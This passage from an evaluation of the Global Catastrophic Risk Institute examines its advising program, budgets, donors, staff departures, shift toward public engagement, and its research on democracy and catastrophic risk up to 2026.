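It's also unclear what participants would have done without GCRI. Uliana Certan, an international relations scholar, had read 80,000 Hours' advice, joined the effective altruism community and gained a place in WANBAM's program before meeting Fitzgerald, who became Certan's mentor. Gouiran was already in a summer research program on existential risk. People this motivated might well have found another way into the field. GCRI could make more difference to people with no such community nearby, and after the first round it reported a large unmet demand in those places. But most of the people who replied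 in 2021 lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, where several of the field's organizations are.

Donors would have learned more from a short survey of everyone GCRI had advised, taken a year or two after their calls, than from the number of calls. GCRI could have asked what work people were doing and whether the advice had changed their plans. The answers would still have relied on participants' guesses about what they would otherwise have done, but the survey would have included people for whom the program did nothing.

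### Does advising help GCRI's research?

GCRI also ran the program because it helped its own research. In mid-2020 it said that, in its experience, advising and research could reinforce each other, even though they might seem to compete for its limited time. Calls helped it find people with useful skills, who moved its projects forward and gained research experience and contacts by doing so.

The 2020 round was well suited to this because it was for people interested in GCRI's AI projects, so almost anyone who wrote was a possible collaborator. The fellowship is further evidence, since ten of the first 12 fellows had come through the program. A small think tank would struggle to find that many capable people through ordinary recruitment, especially when it could pay most of them little or nothing.

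The argument is weaker for people who only want advice. In 2022 the most common interest was learning about catastrophic risk in general, which 17 of the 73 respondents mentioned. About half of the participants in 2023 were pursuing careers in AI governance. Advising them may be good for the field, but it takes time from GCRI's research unless some of them go on to contribute.

Collaboration also takes time. Norris wrote that the most helpful part of the fellowship was how much time GCRI spent explaining each stage of a project, from choosing its scope to writing it up. In Martin's case, GCRI had already come up with many of the paper's main ideas. An experienced researcher working alone might have finished some of this work sooner, but would not have trained anyone.

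GCRI's publication counts don't show whether having more collaborators increased its output. It published seven pieces in 2020 and nine in 2021, when it had more collaborators but had also hired another researcher. In 2022 it had only four fellows and again published nine pieces. Some of those may have begun with the larger group of collaborators the year before, so a fall in collaboration could take more than a year to affect the count.

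## Staff and funding: the plan to grow and what followed

Many people who worked on GCRI's projects were outside collaborators. GCRI's fourth plan for 2021 was to fund more of them and, if it had the money, to hire at least one full time.

GCRI was pleased with how part-time and temporary arrangements had worked in 2020. They had given it access to talented people, some of whom weren't available for full-time work. They also suited its "relatively conservative" growth strategy, since a short contract is easier to end than a permanent job if donations fall.

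In its 2019 report, GCRI asked for up to $1.5 million, six times its annual budget, to expand and to keep operating for longer. It was already in touch with several people who could join. In its 2020 report, it asked for money without naming an amount and didn't explain the change. The pandemic is one possible reason. Another is that the target had proved unrealistic, since GCRI had only about $600,000 in hand or pledged at the end of 2020.

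### Budgets and reserves

The budgets and reserves below come from GCRI's annual reports. The spending figures come from the reviewer who assesses AI safety organizations each year for donors.

| Annual report | Annual budget | Spent that year | Reserves would last until | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Beginning of 2021 | Up to $1.5 million |
| 2020 | $300,000 | $300,000 | Beginning of 2022 | No amount given |
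| 2021 | $400,000 | $415,000 | Beginning of 2023 | No amount given |
| 2022 | $350,000 | – | Early 2024 | No amount given |

The budgets and the spending agree closely, but the reviewer probably got the spending figures from GCRI. Outsiders can't check either against a tax return, because GCRI is a project of its fiscal sponsor and doesn't file its own. When GCRI moved to its present sponsor from Blue Marble Space, it explained that fiscal sponsorship can suit projects too small to justify becoming separate organizations.

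GCRI's 2021 spending was close to the figure of about $400,000 it had given the reviewer as its plan. Spending rose by 38% that year, compared with 20% the year before. That is fast for a conservative strategy, though the increase was only $115,000, and GCRI added one full-time employee.

At the planned spending of $400,000 a year, the $600,000 GCRI had at the end of 2020 would have lasted a year and a half. But GCRI told the reviewer that it had only about a year's money for its core operations and more than that for outside collaborators. This is probably because donors had given some of the money for particular projects.

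Suppose GCRI spent $300,000 a year on core operations and $100,000 on collaborators, and had $300,000 set aside for each. The core money would run out after one year and the collaborators' money after three, even though the total would cover a year and a half of combined spending. These amounts are invented, but they show why the shorter estimate matters more to the staff. The shorter estimate also fits GCRI's statement that its reserves would last until the beginning of 2022.

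A year later GCRI again had about $600,000, so new donations and pledges in 2021 must have roughly matched its spending. In all four reports, its reserves covered only a little over a year of spending. GCRI raised more money as it grew, but also spent more, and never built the longer reserves it had hoped for in 2019.

### Donors and earmarked money

Gordon Irlam donated to GCRI for AI work in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In *December Newsletter*, Fitzgerald (2021) announced another $200,000 from Irlam for AI work in 2022, more than half of GCRI's planned spending that year. Irlam also paid for the advising program in several years, and GCRI was still thanking Irlam for that support in 2023.

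The other main source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which wealthy donors support work on the long-term future. GCRI received $140,000 through the fund in 2020, with $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. According to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 through the fund by June 2022. That is about two-fifths of what GCRI spent between the start of 2019 and the middle of 2022, although some of the money from the fund may have been for later use.

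GCRI had so few large donors that its research depended heavily on what they wanted to fund. In 2019 it had said that it would especially welcome money for comparing risks, but in 2021 Irlam's funding kept its research on AI.

Earmarking is only part of the explanation. The grants from Tallinn and McCaleb were for general support, so GCRI could have spent them on nuclear war or on comparing risks. GCRI hasn't said how it used them. They may have gone toward salaries and administration, which project grants often don't fully cover.

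### Hires and departures

GCRI carried out its plan to hire a collaborator, but the larger team didn't last.

| Date | Change | Core team afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | McKenna Fitzgerald joins as project manager and research assistant | 4 |
| 2021 | Andrea Owe joins as research associate | 5 |
| December 2021 | Robert de Neufville leaves | 4 |
| End of 2022 | Owe leaves | 3 |
| January 2023 | Fitzgerald leaves | 2 |
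| Late 2024 | Tony Barrett leaves the core team | 1 |

Owe was the kind of hire GCRI had described. She began as an intern there in 2018, working on the ethics of outer space while studying for a master's degree in philosophy. In 2020 she did contract work on AI ethics, and in 2021 GCRI hired her full time, saying that increased funding had made this possible.

De Neufville left at the end of that year. He had been involved with GCRI since 2013 and became its director of communications in 2016, but he didn't work there full-time until 2019. GCRI promoted Fitzgerald to deputy director and put off further hiring until it knew what it needed and how much money it had. Its later annual reports don't mention any new staff.

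Baum later dated the team's peak of five people to 2021–2022, but it was that large for less than a year because de Neufville left. It also had less working capacity than a team of five normally would, because Barrett was doing his NIST work through two Berkeley organizations.

At the end of 2022, GCRI said its team would shrink because Owe was leaving. It didn't mention Fitzgerald, who left within weeks, as GCRI confirmed in its August 2023 newsletter. That left only the two founders. In January 2023, GCRI published a statement acknowledging that its team now consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds, and said it was unhappy about this. Two years earlier, it had been looking for ways to make the whole field more diverse.

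GCRI said de Neufville and Owe were leaving to pursue other activities, and it gave no reason for Fitzgerald's departure. At the end of 2022, it expected its reserves to last until early 2024. But a year's reserves offer little job security, and people may have left partly for that reason. Funding could also explain why GCRI didn't replace them.

The founders continued to work with outside partners. For GCRI's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a team led by GCRI and the company Nemesys Insights surveyed 168 scientists about how the pandemic began. GCRI described 2023 in its annual report as a relatively quiet year of "learning and transition". But its work that year included a report on policies that address several catastrophic risks at once, a subject closer to its original purpose than the AI papers of 2021.

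Barrett left the core team in late 2024 for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, in a center that assesses risks to critical infrastructure. The job prevented him from continuing as director of research, but GCRI kept him as a senior advisor. Baum was then the only member of the core team.

### Help for researchers hurt by the pandemic

There is no record that GCRI carried out its plan to fund researchers who were struggling to find work. In its 2021 report, it described expanding its network of collaborators but did not say how many it paid or whether any had lost work because of the pandemic.

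Some of the people GCRI paid may have been in that position. GCRI also offered to cover the publication fee for a limited number of papers in a journal issue on AI governance that Baum was editing. The offer could have helped researchers who were short of money, but GCRI didn't connect it to the pandemic.

### The turn toward the public in 2022

GCRI began 2022 with a set of research projects and expected to grow further. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February put the danger of nuclear war in the news, and extreme weather that summer drew attention to climate change. In November the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, so journalists became interested in the field itself.

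GCRI concluded that the field had grown but that very few people in it were explaining events to the public. It thought its knowledge of many risks could be useful for this work. Baum wrote a series of long Twitter threads about the war, and in the fall GCRI followed them with outreach to journalists. GCRI drew on a model of the probability of nuclear war that it had published in 2018.

By the end of the year, GCRI expected public engagement to become a larger part of its work, possibly at the expense of research. It had made no final decision and was wary of the online harassment that can come with a public role. It said it was seeking money only to continue its operations and its work with outside collaborators, not to expand its team. Three years earlier it had wanted $1.5 million, largely to grow.

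The departures made this change harder, because a team of two had to keep up the research and the advising program while taking on a more public role. In the first part of 2023, GCRI reported two popular articles by Baum, both in local outlets, about urban design and climate change around New York. These reached people outside the field but did not address the national debate about nuclear war that had prompted the new direction.

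### Baum's explanation

In December 2021, when the team was near its largest, Baum named limited capacity as one of GCRI's three main problems (*AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*). He said GCRI was developing the organization to deal with it, but three years later he was working alone.

In GCRI's report for 2024, Baum acknowledged that five people had been a small team for a decade-old organization. He wrote that GCRI had faced an environment with more interest in specific risks than in its work across them. But he took "full responsibility" and said GCRI could have done much differently. He had spent part of the year on changes he thought he should have made long before, though he didn't say what they were.

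There is good evidence for the first part of this explanation. GCRI had made the same complaint in 2019, well before the team shrank, and Irlam's donations for AI were a large share of its income. But Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also works on several risks, and it planned to spend £1.2 million in 2020–21. Tallinn, who helped found that center, also gave GCRI general support, so at least one major donor was willing to pay for such work. The Cambridge center has a famous university behind it, but its budget still suggests that a broad agenda doesn't have to keep an organization as small as GCRI.

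Baum considered closing GCRI but decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that compares risks and looks at how they affect each other, though he wrote that there was no guarantee of success. That need is a good reason for someone to do the work, but it doesn't show that a one-person institute is the best place for it.

### GCRI in 2026

Baum still leads GCRI, which has moved to a new website. The annual reports on the old site end with 2024. Baum writes in *Bio* that the advising program has run for seven years and supported more than 300 people, which implies another round in 2025.

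GCRI's research has changed direction again. Baum (2026) lists seven articles since April 2025 in a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk, covering subjects such as political corruption and how citizens organize. In March 2026 GCRI published a collection of articles on world peace by outside experts. In August it published a report on how militaries affect catastrophic risk, by Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security. GCRI can therefore still bring people together for a large project, as it did when it had more staff.

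In the series on democracy, Baum also questions the kind of policy outreach that GCRI had planned for 2021. He now thinks that experts who give neutral advice directly to officials leave ordinary citizens out, and he applies that criticism to much of his own career. He argues that experts should help citizens organize and press for better policies. One of his examples is the nuclear arms control movement of the 1980s, which he believes helped end the Cold War.

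A few successful campaigns don't show how often this approach works, and Baum acknowledges that citizens can also campaign for harmful policies, such as opposition to nuclear power. GCRI would also find the approach difficult to carry out, since organizing large numbers of people usually takes more staff than writing to a standards body. The work Baum lists from 2025 and 2026 is still mostly research and commentary. He doesn't give GCRI's current budget or say whether it has hired anyone since Barrett left.
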